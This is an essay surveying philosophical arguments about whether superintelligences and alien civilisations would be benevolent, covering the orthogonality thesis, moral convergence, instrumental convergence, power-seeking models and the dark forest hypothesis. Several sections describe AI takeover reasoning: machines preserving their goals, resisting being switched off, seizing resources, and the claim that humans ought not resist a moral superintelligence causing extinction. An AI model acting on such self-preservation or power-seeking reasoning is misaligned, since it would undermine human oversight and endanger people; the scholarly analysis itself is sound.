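The second premise is plausible because moral reasoning is a kind of reasoning, and a cleverer mind should be better at spotting contradictions and foreseeing consequences. Bostrom wrote in his 2003 paper that, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking. Dung also mentions evidence from humans: the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observed that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. This is better evidence than Armstrong's hand-picked list of scientists because it is about proportions. But the Nazis persecuted many of these scientists as Jews, which gave them a reason to oppose the regime that was unrelated to intelligence. And two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

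Dung reports a more interesting hypothesis from the philosopher Peter Railton, based partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Railton suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethically relevant features may have a common source, so that it would be hard to remove the second without damaging the first. An immoral superintelligence would then be possible but unlikely. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as strictly stated, but it would make technology informative about values. The evidence comes from a single species, though, and other kinds of minds may learn about the world in other ways.

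Dung replies that a mind can understand morality without being motivated by it. A superintelligence could give the best answers to ethical questions while wanting only to make paperclips, much as a historian of religion can know what a faith demands without feeling bound by it. Dung thinks a critic of the orthogonality thesis has to show that a mind can't acquire certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. Heylighen tries to show this with an argument from the frame problem. Dung leaves open whether the ability to solve a wide range of complicated real-world problems might constrain a mind's goals in some such way.

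### Being moved by it

Dung argues that the third premise does not close the gap between understanding and motivation. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it does not predict how moral knowledge will affect a mind. Strong internalists usually accept that there could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no inclination to follow it. They deny only that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. Perhaps she uses "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong". On the same view, a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would not have made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting".

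"Grasping" a moral truth can mean two things. If it means being able to answer any question about the truth, then intelligence is probably enough, but the professor shows that someone can do this without being motivated by it. If it also includes being moved by the truth, then the third premise is true by definition, and the second already assumes that intelligent minds will be moved. The argument needs a single meaning that makes both premises true.

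Advanced minds may be most likely to agree about the value of pleasure and pain. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss the idea that goodness is a property of conscious experiences, and that having a good experience makes a person more likely to believe it is good. Similarly, someone who has been badly burned needs little argument to believe that pain is bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this view but don't think anyone should be confident in it. It would also apply only to conscious minds, and Schneider suspects that the most intelligent machines will not be conscious. Even a conscious mind could know that its own pain is bad without caring about anyone else's.

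If moral beliefs do motivate, some minds will have a reason to avoid them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to our reluctance to be lectured about our obligation to give to charity. If a paperclip maximiser predicted that studying ethics would make it care about something else, it would expect fewer paperclips to be made and would therefore avoid the subject. So if the third premise is true, some minds have a reason to make the second one false. They might not always succeed, because a mind that has to predict the behaviour of moral beings may learn a good deal of ethics by doing so.

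Many internalists hold weaker views. Some think moral judgements move only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others think stronger motives can outweigh the moral one, which implies that the fourth premise is false. The same follows from Bostrom's suggestion that an agent could have overriding standing desires.

### A missing faculty

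Bostrom replies that a flawless planner might be unable to recognise moral facts. This denies the second premise, so the reply works even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them. It can look like a verbal trick, because he defines intelligence narrowly, leaving out whatever ability the planner lacks.

One way to test the reply is to drop the word "intelligence" and ask whether a civilisation could build starships without the moral faculty. That depends on whether the faculty helps to build them. A colour-blind engineer cannot see that a wire is red, but she can measure the light it reflects and do the wiring as well as anyone. A morally blind mind might similarly rely on non-moral facts. It could predict a revolt against an unjust ruler by knowing that the ruler's subjects are hungry, angry and armed, and would also need to know that the ruler is unjust only if injustice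 has effects beyond those of the hunger and anger.

The reply therefore seems to save the orthogonality thesis, and it does more than redefine a word. Bostrom chose a narrow sense of "intelligence" to predict what different systems would do, and a mind that isn't fully rational can still be very powerful. But his thesis requires only that a morally blind superintelligence be possible. If Railton is right that the two kinds of sensitivity develop together, such minds could be rare, and a starfaring civilisation would probably not be morally blind.

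### Humean and Kantian superintelligences

In *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015), the philosopher Tim Mulgan contrasts two kinds of superintelligence. A Humean one uses whatever it learns to satisfy the desires it already has. A Kantian one, named after the 18th-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, recognises that some things are worth wanting and others are not. Its desires change as it learns and eventually match those of other rational minds. One reader objected that Kant's basic moral principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. The contrast is useful even if the second kind doesn't match Kant's own view.

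Mulgan grants that the Humean view seems reasonable for machines. Programs built to fight wars, prove theorems or comfort lonely people would have to change a great deal to end up with the same goals. He also grants that convergence might apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, and that a machine could be extremely effective without being such an agent. Yet he thinks anyone hoping for a *reliably* friendly superintelligence has to take Kant seriously, because a machine could reliably benefit humans only if it knew first-hand what frustration, pleasure and distress are like. That knowledge would make it a rational agent, and if Kant is right, its values would converge with those of other such agents, whatever its makers intended.

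Mulgan suggests how this might happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with almost any goal. In trying to understand the universe fully, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and the discovery might change what they want. It is doubtful that the discovery would have this effect. A woman who learns that her parents had her to inherit the farm can still decide to become a dentist. Similarly, a mind could learn what the universe is for and keep its existing goals, unless something like the third premise is true.

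In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to reach a Kantian conclusion from assumptions that Bostrom already accepts. He argues from how a machine could come to have a complicated goal. He does not rely on the view, best defended by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, that any agent with a consistent policy for acting is thereby ethical. Allan Gibbard had answered Korsgaard with the example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering.

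Even the goal "maximise paperclips" is far from precise. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, simulated paperclips, or paperclips that nobody will ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine must learn what its goal is. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and if that standard were a deeper goal, the deeper goal would be the real final one. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The machine would fit its beliefs and possible goals together as well as it could, with all of them open to revision. People seem to do something similar when they work out what they really want.

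He then extends coherence in three steps:

- **To future selves.** The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who has the same indifference to future Tuesdays as Parfit's character. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. She may have to hire thugs to drag her to the appointment. A coherent agent would not be at war with itself in this way.
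- **To successors.** A machine can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that pursues its goals.
- **To predecessors.** The machine will see that its designers aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its successors at its own. It will therefore prefer an interpretation of its goal that they would recognise, such as making *useful* paperclips. Even if the designer was a mad scientist, her goals have no sharp boundary with other people's. The machine ends up reconciling everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

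The step to predecessors is the weakest in Petersen's argument. A machine has a reason to give its own goals to its successors, who will then bring about more of what it wants. Serving its predecessors' goals brings no such benefit. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet they use contraception without apparent incoherence. Petersen can reply that a machine still unsure of its goal should consult whoever gave it that goal, but the designer's intentions are better evidence of the goal than everyone else's wishes. The problem is worse for extraterrestrial machines, because their predecessors would not be human. Such a machine might be scrupulous towards its makers' descendants and have no similar reason to consider us.

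Petersen allows for another exception, in which someone might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so exactly that the machine has nothing left to learn. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%.

### Reflection from similar starting points

Minds could also converge even if there are no moral truths. If they started with similar values and thought carefully, they might correct the same mistakes and end up with the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this kind of convergence in humanity's future, asking whether most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to promote it. Part of the case for optimism is that people with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, and that many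 moral disputes are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could settle many such disputes, and could reflect for the equivalent of millions of years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think such convergence is unlikely. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them doesn't show that people have the same final goals. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences can both support a new hospital. But with enough technology, the first might aim for a life of undifferentiated bliss, which the second could regard as nearly worthless. People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president announced a revelation during a long dispute with the US government.

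They also point out that humans have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot will still be close together after 10 metres, whichever way they each walk. But if their directions differ by just 5 degrees, they'll be nearly 9 miles apart after 100 miles. If reflection is like this, more intelligence could drive similar minds further apart. The comparison assumes that nothing steers the walkers towards the same destination, and a believer in moral truth would dispute that.

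Even if everyone became a classical utilitarian and wanted as much happiness as possible, they would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brains produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. They require such close agreement because they are asking whether the future will achieve most of the value it could. Our question requires much less agreement, since two civilisations could disagree about the best possible experience and still both refuse to exterminate a weaker species.

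Their discussion of aliens is more of a problem for the optimist. They distinguish three possibilities: almost no minds converge; humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs; or many humans, aliens and AIs all converge. They find the second the least plausible, though it is a popular view, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. Something outside human nature, such as better arguments for the correct view, would have to lead people there, and it might lead aliens there too. If there are no moral truths, then, reflection gives us little reason to expect agreement with aliens, whose starting points may be very different. But if humans did converge closely after long reflection, that would be some evidence that other species would as well.

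Reflection also matters only if those in power want to act on its conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw a comparison with politicians, who choose advisers to help carry out their views rather than question those views. A small group might also settle a civilisation's course before anyone had reflected for long.

A civilisation's wealth could make up for some of this. Suppose its satisfaction from spending x on itself is log x, and its satisfaction from spending y on others is a·y, where a is very small. An extra unit spent on itself is worth 1/x, which falls as x grows, while an extra unit spent on others is always worth a. Once x reaches 1/a, the civilisation gets more satisfaction from giving each further unit to others. A civilisation with a thousand times that much wealth would give away 99.9% of it, even though it cared only slightly about anyone else.

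MacAskill and Moorhouse think this argument has some force, but not all selfish wants level off. Someone might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to himself. If an amount z of shrines gives satisfaction b·z, and b is larger than a, all the surplus goes to shrines. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that the world's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, give away roughly $50 billion a year. This is about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Technology can make it easier to help others, but a civilisation will do so only if it already has some concern for them and no stronger wants that more money can keep satisfying.

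### Norms among powerful civilisations

Civilisations that never come to share final goals might still follow the same rules. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members could include galactic civilisations, superintelligences, a God, or the operators of a simulation in which we live. He is very uncertain whether the observable universe contains other civilisations, and his case for a host relies more on an infinite universe, a multiverse or the possibility that we are simulated.

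Bostrom describes several ways such a host could develop norms. Its members' values might converge as they mature. Those who meet might work out rules as countries do, and two at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. Members too far apart to communicate might still predict one another's choices and adjust their own. A rule could hold between such civilisations if each would rather not cheat those it expects to cooperate.

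Following these norms would be more than self-interest if members felt obliged to respect them, as a guest follows the rules of the house. But Bostrom expects superintelligences to comply where it serves their interests, and thinks moral reasons might move only those that already have moral motives. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider instrumental reasons for good behaviour, lasting benevolent dispositions and valuing human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely in very intelligent machines unless somebody designs for it.

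Norms based on prudence do not require the parties to share values at the start, but they depend heavily on the balance of power, because each party must have something to gain or fear from the others. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, partly to avoid fighting one another, and no African ruler took part. A peaceful order among starfaring civilisations could be just as harsh for weaker societies.

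Bostrom says that cosmic norms might reflect preferences weighted by power, and the voting schemes he lists include one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of energy. Humanity would count as much as any other civilisation under the first scheme, but under the second its 1.9 × 10¹³ watts would give it about one vote for every five trillion held by a Type II civilisation with 10²⁶ watts. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that past moral progress owed a lot to groups who could protest, strike and argue for themselves, which the roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day cannot do. Humans might have about as little leverage over a Type II civilisation as those chickens have over humans.

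A civilisation that doesn't know whether a more powerful one is watching may treat those weaker than itself as it hopes stronger ones will treat it. Bostrom notes that agents who don't know their own position can have prudential reasons that resemble moral ones, and that these reasons may weaken as the agents learn more. Technological progress could therefore undermine this good behaviour. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) objects that the whole framework rests on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether both would think alike.

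Trade could protect humans even if only a few members of a civilisation cared about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds better, if the majority gave up little by doing so. A galactic civilisation would give up almost nothing by sparing Earth, so a small group of sympathisers might be able to pay for it. But they would need their own resources and protection from extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless Bob pays her, and anyone known to care about humans could be threatened in the same way.

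### Convergence that leaves humans out

Even if all four premises are true and an advanced civilisation does whatever morality requires, humans might fare badly. Suppose the correct morality is to create as much happiness as possible, counting every mind equally, and the civilisation can run a very happy mind on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. The sunlight that reaches Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, could support nearly nine million billion of these minds, or about a million for every living human. An impartial maximiser would count our deaths as a loss, but it would still take the sunlight because the new minds' happiness would outweigh that loss. It might offer to run us as software, but only if our minds produced as much happiness per watt as the ones it could design. Baum and colleagues imagine a harmful civilisation that is impartial in this way.

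A morality that included a right not to be killed would forbid this, so the outcome depends on what the moral truths are. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, if moral truths exist, the correct view would strike most people as very weird and even alien. Mulgan warns that superintelligences designed to be friendly might realise that we do not matter, and reluctantly set us aside for some higher purpose. We could then be worse off than if their makers had never tried to make them friendly. A young, benevolent civilisation might likewise become indifferent because it had grown wiser.

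Practical Ethics similarly argues that visitors whose morality is far ahead of ours might be right to treat us in ways we find horrific, just as equal rights for women once horrified most people. If so, humans who hid from them, as Hawking advised, would be selfishly shirking a moral duty. Dung accepts that a moral superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good, and adds that we probably ought not to resist in that case.

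Advanced minds might also converge on goals that have nothing to do with morality. Bostrom suggests that when civilisations fail to give their machines the goals they intended, nearly all the failures might produce similar goals, though nobody understands the process well enough to know. Even machines with values that are identical in one sense could be rivals. If each wants high reward *for itself*, they have a strong reason to compete for resources such as electricity.

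## What different goals have in common: resources, security and expansion

Two machines may compete for electricity even if one's goal is to make paperclips and the other's is to prove theorems, since both need power. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. If the claim is true, an observer could predict some of an advanced civilisation's behaviour without knowing its final goals.

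### Bostrom's five categories

Bostrom, building on two 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, describes five instrumental goals that would help achieve many different final goals in many situations. He also gives exceptions to most of them.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy with the same goal would do the work equally well |
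| Goal preservation | A future self with the same goal will keep pursuing it | Partners will only deal with an agent that visibly adopts a goal they trust |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning produces better plans | The agent has reliable advisers, or thinking costs more than it gains |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent wants | The invention would help rebels overthrow the agent |
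| Resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project | Rivals already hold everything within reach |

Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of a creature that stops needing intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Goal preservation is probably the most disputed item. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent has no general tendency to preserve its goals. Giving up a goal doesn't count as failing to take the means to it, because the agent no longer has that goal. Someone who stops wanting to be a doctor isn't irrational for skipping medical school. But the argument seems less convincing for an agent that can foresee the change and, like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, judges it by its current goal.

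Technology is the item on the list that matters most for our question. If nearly every final goal gives a civilisation a reason to improve its technology, then civilisations with very different values are about equally likely to become advanced, at least as far as motivation goes. By Bayes' theorem, we could then infer little from advanced technology about which of those values a civilisation has. Advanced technology would still be evidence against goals it does not serve, such as living exactly as one's ancestors did, but it would hardly help us distinguish a civilisation that wants knowledge from one that wants monuments.

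### Harm without malice, and expansion for a modest goal

A superintelligence that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would need no raw materials for its product, but it could use matter and energy to build and run more computers, and so calculate more digits. Bostrom argues that such a machine would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats. Like a paperclip maximiser, it could therefore endanger humans without any ill will, because they live on material it could use and might try to switch it off.

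Even a civilisation with modest goals might not leave its neighbours alone. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. It could use resources from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways to run the planet, and to build stronger defences around it. These benefits might be small, but so might the resources needed to obtain them. A civilisation with self-replicating probes, also known as *von Neumann probes*, would need only one successful launch, because that probe's descendants could spread through much of the observable universe. If the first probe takes almost no resources to build and launch, even a tiny improvement in the planet's safety is enough to justify it.

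Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop expansion. A civilisation that cares little about the distant future will give little weight to resources a probe would collect 100 million years from now, but it will give equally little weight to the resources spent on launching that probe then. A limited goal may not stop expansion either. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to count them again, and then to check the counting, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

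These arguments assume that expansion takes few of the agent's resources and carries little risk. If the probes might develop goals of their own and come back as enemies, a civilisation that cared only about its home planet could reasonably decide not to launch any. Bostrom's conclusion is also about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He says the possibility of other powerful superintelligences raises strategic problems that nobody fully understands.

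### A toy model

A simple model shows how to predict an agent's choice without knowing its goals. Suppose an agent can either *take* outcome A now, or *wait* and choose later among outcomes B, C and D. Because we don't know what it wants, we draw the value it puts on each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

By symmetry, each of the four outcomes has a 1/4 chance of being the agent's favourite. Waiting is the better action if the favourite is B, C or D, so

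P(wait) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4.

If k outcomes can be reached by waiting, the probability is k/(k + 1), so 99 outcomes would make it 99%. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter.

The main idea behind instrumental convergence seems to be that surviving or having more energy usually gives an agent more futures to choose from, so its favourite is more likely to be among them.

The model leaves out costs. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and waiting carries a probability q of a disaster that the agent values at 0. If the best of B, C and D is worth m, then waiting is worth (1 − q)m on average, and A is worth less than that with probability (1 − q)m. The best of three such values averages 3/4, so

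P(wait) = 3/4 × (1 − q).

A one-in-three risk of disaster lowers the probability of waiting to 1/2, and at higher risks the agent will more often take A. The outcomes also have to be distinct. If B, C and D were copies of one prize, all worth the same to the agent, the probability of waiting would be 1/2 even with no risk.

### How far the prediction goes

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow uses a longer version of this game, in which each day the agent may take that day's prize or wait for the next. Gallow agrees that an agent with randomly chosen desires would probably wait, but doubts that this supports most of Bostrom's list, mainly because something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many things, but trying to become a billionaire would take too much time and probably wouldn't work, so Gallow doesn't try. Similarly,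 an AI whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first.

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligence whose desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. We could predict nothing about a single choice between two actions, because it would be equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated cases, Gallow finds that the superintelligence is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, often prefers to keep its present desires, and tends to favour choices that lead to more choices later.

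None of these tendencies is the same as a wish to survive or to own things. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option and many start with roulette so, other things being equal, a random agent that makes a plan and sticks to it will probably pull the trigger. A preference for leaving less to chance could also give an agent a reason not to make itself cleverer, because it can't foresee what a cleverer version would do.

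Gallow's even odds between two actions can mislead. In the toy model, A is as likely to beat B as B is to beat A, but three of the four possible favourites still require the agent to wait. Similarly, if most of the best plans open to a civilisation began with better technology, we could expect it to seek better technology even though no single plan was especially likely. The dispute is therefore about how many real choices resemble the toy model.

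Gallow's method of drawing desires at random may also understate convergence. Gallow's agent can have any preference between any two complete histories of the world, so it might strongly prefer one history to another that differs only in which button it pressed. A paperclip maximiser cares about only one feature of the world, so a stock of steel is useful to it in many different situations. Most goals that we can imagine a civilisation having are more like the paperclip maximiser's.

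Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* considers agents that care only about final outcomes, and finds somewhat more truth in the idea. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. If one position allows everything another allows and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. If a position expands the agent's options in every direction, as a large store of energy might, the agent will choose it with probability 1, because it can then get slightly more of whatever it wants.

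But real choices usually involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. His proof uses two positions, here called *shield* and *reach*, in a case with ten possible outcomes. An agent with shield can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. An agent with reach can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that outcome has a probability of 3/12 and the others 1/12 each.

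Now compare an agent that is easy to please, for which nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, with an agent that is hard to please, for which one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0. Each uses its position as well as it can:

| Agent | Expected value with shield | Expected value with reach |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Whether an agent prefers protection or greater reach depends on how easily it is satisfied. A civilisation content with almost any future except its own destruction might put everything into defence, while one that wanted a single rare achievement might neglect its defences to pursue it. We can't tell which kind we are dealing with unless we already know something about its goals.

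Tarsney's main exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected value could prefer another position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. A post-Singularity mind without rivals might have a good chance of getting such power. In a world of many comparable agents, seeking power is risky and can rule out other good things, such as a quiet private life, so convergence is much less useful for predicting what agents will do.

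One agent's power need not come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each would accept anyone's suggestion. Each friend therefore has complete power over the toppings. When agents want incompatible things and won't give way, power becomes at least partly competitive. Even then, they may not want power enough to destroy each other for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a nation-state can seek power without destroying every competitor, since it may also care at least a little about people in other states.

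### The dark forest

Rivalry is most dangerous when rivals don't know each other's intentions. In *The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, civilisations are like armed hunters in a forest at night. Any hunter who finds another shoots, so they all keep quiet. Some people now offer this as a solution to the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a universe with a vast number of planets.

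Liu starts from two axioms, that survival is every civilisation's primary need, and that civilisations keep expanding while the amount of matter stays the same. He adds two ideas. One is the *chain of suspicion*. Even if both civilisations are peaceful, they may doubt that we are, and we may doubt that they believe us. The other is the *technological explosion*, the possibility that a backward civilisation will suddenly overtake an advanced one. Distance increases this risk. Suppose we see a civilisation 100 light years away and send a weapon at a tenth of the speed of light. Our information is already 100 years old and the weapon takes 1,000 years to arrive, so the target will have had 1,100 years to develop since the moment we saw, which is longer than humans have had guns.

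A simple inequality captures the argument for attacking. Let p be the probability that the other civilisation will destroy ours if we leave it alone, and r the probability that attacking it will lead to our destruction, for instance by revealing where we are. Let L be the loss if we are destroyed, and c every other cost of the attack, including any regret. An attack then looks worthwhile if

pL > rL + c.

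If survival matters far more than anything else, L is so large that c hardly counts, and the decision depends on whether p is greater than r. A benevolent civilisation has a higher c than an indifferent one because it minds killing, but this may not be enough to stop it from attacking. Even benevolent civilisations might therefore shoot first, according to an article by Matt Williams quoted in Mind Matters (2021).

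The chain of suspicion can make p large even if hardly anyone is aggressive. Suppose 1% of civilisations attack everyone they find. Another 4% attack if they think the chance of being attacked is at least 1%, a further 15% if it is at least 5%, and the remaining 80% if it is at least 20%. The aggressive 1% cause the 4% to attack, which raises the chance to 5%. The 15% then attack, which raises it to 20%, so the remaining 80% attack too, although 99% of civilisations would have preferred peace. If the 15% attacked only when the chance was at least 6%, the process would stop at 5%. A small difference in nervousness can therefore determine whether 5% of civilisations attack or all of them do.

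This is a form of the *Hobbesian trap*, or Schelling's dilemma, which Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* discusses as a model of first contact. An armed householder and an armed burglar who meet in the dark may both shoot, even if each would rather the other just left.

The trap makes it risky to infer values from an attack. In the example, 99 of every 100 attackers prefer peace and attack only to protect themselves.

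In *Dark Forest Theory* (2026), Changkun Ou shows that Liu's two axioms alone are not enough to derive the dark forest hypothesis. Ou then adds conditions and works out when silence and pre-emptive attack are equilibria, meaning that no civilisation would gain by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs.

The dark forest hypothesis assumes that civilisations are hard to see, which is one of its most doubtful assumptions. *the dark forest hypothesis is absurd*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, calls this the most crucial of the story's unstated assumptions. Earth has had noticeable oxygen in its atmosphere for about two billion years, and anyone nearby with a good enough telescope could have detected it. Hiding our radio signals now might conceal that life here has technology, but it wouldn't conceal the life itself.

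The attack also has to destroy its target completely. A civilisation that had spread over many moving habitats could survive the first attack and strike back, which raises r. A young civilisation confined to one planet, like ours, is much more vulnerable but less dangerous to others for now.

Finally, the attacker must think it can escape notice. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest many others we haven't seen, and that this could prevent the trap. This might be because an attacker would have to worry about witnesses. If 1,000 hidden civilisations each had an independent 0.1% chance of noticing the attack and destroying the attacker, r would be about 63%, and attacking would usually be foolish. But the possibility of being watched could also make civilisations more afraid to reveal themselves, so having many of them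 doesn't guarantee peace.

According to National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, experts think the dark forest is one of the less likely answers to the Fermi paradox. It could still describe how some civilisations would behave in some circumstances.

### Lane's watchers

Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, uses instrumental convergence to make a more detailed prediction. Lane accepts that we can know nothing about the ultimate goals of an advanced extraterrestrial civilisation, but argues that it would want to protect itself and acquire resources. Like Borisenko, Lane thinks that goods aren't worth carrying between stars, so the resource worth collecting from elsewhere is information. Life on another planet would provide plenty of it. For example, George de Mestral got the idea for Velcro from burdock seeds clinging to his socks and coat, and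 a civilisation on a planet without hooked seeds might never have thought of it.

Lane imagines the civilisation's search for others as a joint project of *Defenders*, who care mainly about security, and *Explorers*, who care mainly about knowledge. The Defenders would veto any deliberate signal to the stars. Both groups would support secret observation, because knowing about a possible enemy helps the Defenders, and an undisturbed culture produces more original information for the Explorers. Self-copying probes travelling at an average of 1% of the speed of light could spread from near the centre of the galaxy throughout its disc in about 5 million years. Some would then watch the planets that seemed most likely to produce a technological civilisation.

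As long as such a planet posed no imminent danger, the probes would go on collecting information. If its inhabitants advanced too far, the danger would outweigh their value as a source of information, and the watchers would destroy them. Lane compares this to a remark by Dick Cheney, then the US vice-president, that a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon had to be treated as a certainty. Lane also argues that if one civilisation in the galaxy believed in the dark forest, all the others would be living in one, whatever they believed.

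This shows how a civilisation could kill us without having any special feelings about us. But self-preservation does not by itself require removing every threat. A civilisation could also deter its neighbours, move away from them, or make them dependent on its trade. Lane replies that cooperation usually needs repeated communication, which would reveal the civilisation's location. Being located is a serious problem for a civilisation with one home, but much less so for one that has already spread out.

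Lane's theory is also hard to test, because watchers skilled enough to hide from us would leave the sky looking much as it would without them. Lane suggests checking whether the best-attested reports of unidentified objects show the behaviour the theory predicts, such as avoiding cities. But witnesses, aircraft and military sensors are unevenly distributed, so any pattern could have an ordinary explanation.

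Lane and Bostrom begin with nearly the same instrumental goals but predict opposite behaviour. Bostrom's superintelligence sends probes in all directions to collect resources across the universe, while Lane's civilisation stays hidden and does not colonise widely. The main difference is that Bostrom assumes there are no rivals, while Lane assumes there might be. So even if we knew that a civilisation wanted security and resources, we couldn't predict its behaviour without also knowing what it believed about its neighbours.

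### Expanding civilisations

The economist Robin Hanson and his co-authors make a prediction about expansion that doesn't depend on what a typical civilisation wants. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *quiet* aliens from *loud* ones, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control. The paper models a kind of loud civilisation called *grabby*, which keeps expanding at a constant speed until it meets another grabby civilisation.

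The evidence for the model is how early we appeared in the universe's history. Suppose that life has to complete n very improbable steps to reach our level. The chance that a planet completes them within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With n = 6, the researchers' middle estimate, a planet that remains habitable twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them around two thousand times as long, so most advanced life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that finds it empty, as we do, has to appear before then.

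From this they estimate that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We don't see them because they expand so fast that their light arrives only shortly before they do. These estimates depend on the explanation being right. If planets around small, long-lived stars are almost never habitable, we may not be early, although Hanson and colleagues argue that this would require very restrictive assumptions.

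The model predicts expansion because of *selection*. On Earth, species and cultures that can spread into empty territory have tended to do so, and have become more common as a result. Hanson and colleagues note that "individual motives are mostly irrelevant" to this effect. Suppose 999 civilisations each stay within one galaxy, while one expands into 100,000. The expansionist civilisation is only 0.1% of the total but holds 99% of the occupied galaxies. Anyone who meets one of these civilisations at its frontier will almost certainly meet the expansionist one.

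Expansion suggests that at least some of a civilisation's members want to expand, or at least that nobody can stop them. But their aim might be to spread a religion, protect young species or make paperclips. The model also makes no assumption about whether grabby civilisations fight when they meet or settle on a border. It even allows them to tolerate new civilisations within their territory, but excludes these newcomers from the count because they would be able to see that they were not alone.

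Lane objects that human empires never paid for large colonies just to benefit the colonists. They wanted goods, power or security, and interstellar colonies would be poor sources of all three. A hundred colonies would also be a hundred times easier to find than one planet, and could turn on one another. This is a good reason to think many civilisations would stay at home, but Hanson and colleagues need only a few exceptions. If a colony can build its own ships, the home planet doesn't have to pay for the next colony. A stronger objection is that a well-coordinated civilisation could forbid expansion everywhere at once. Hanson and colleagues expect coordination to be difficult over such distances, but a civilisation that sent out loyal police probes before anyone else could leave might manage it.

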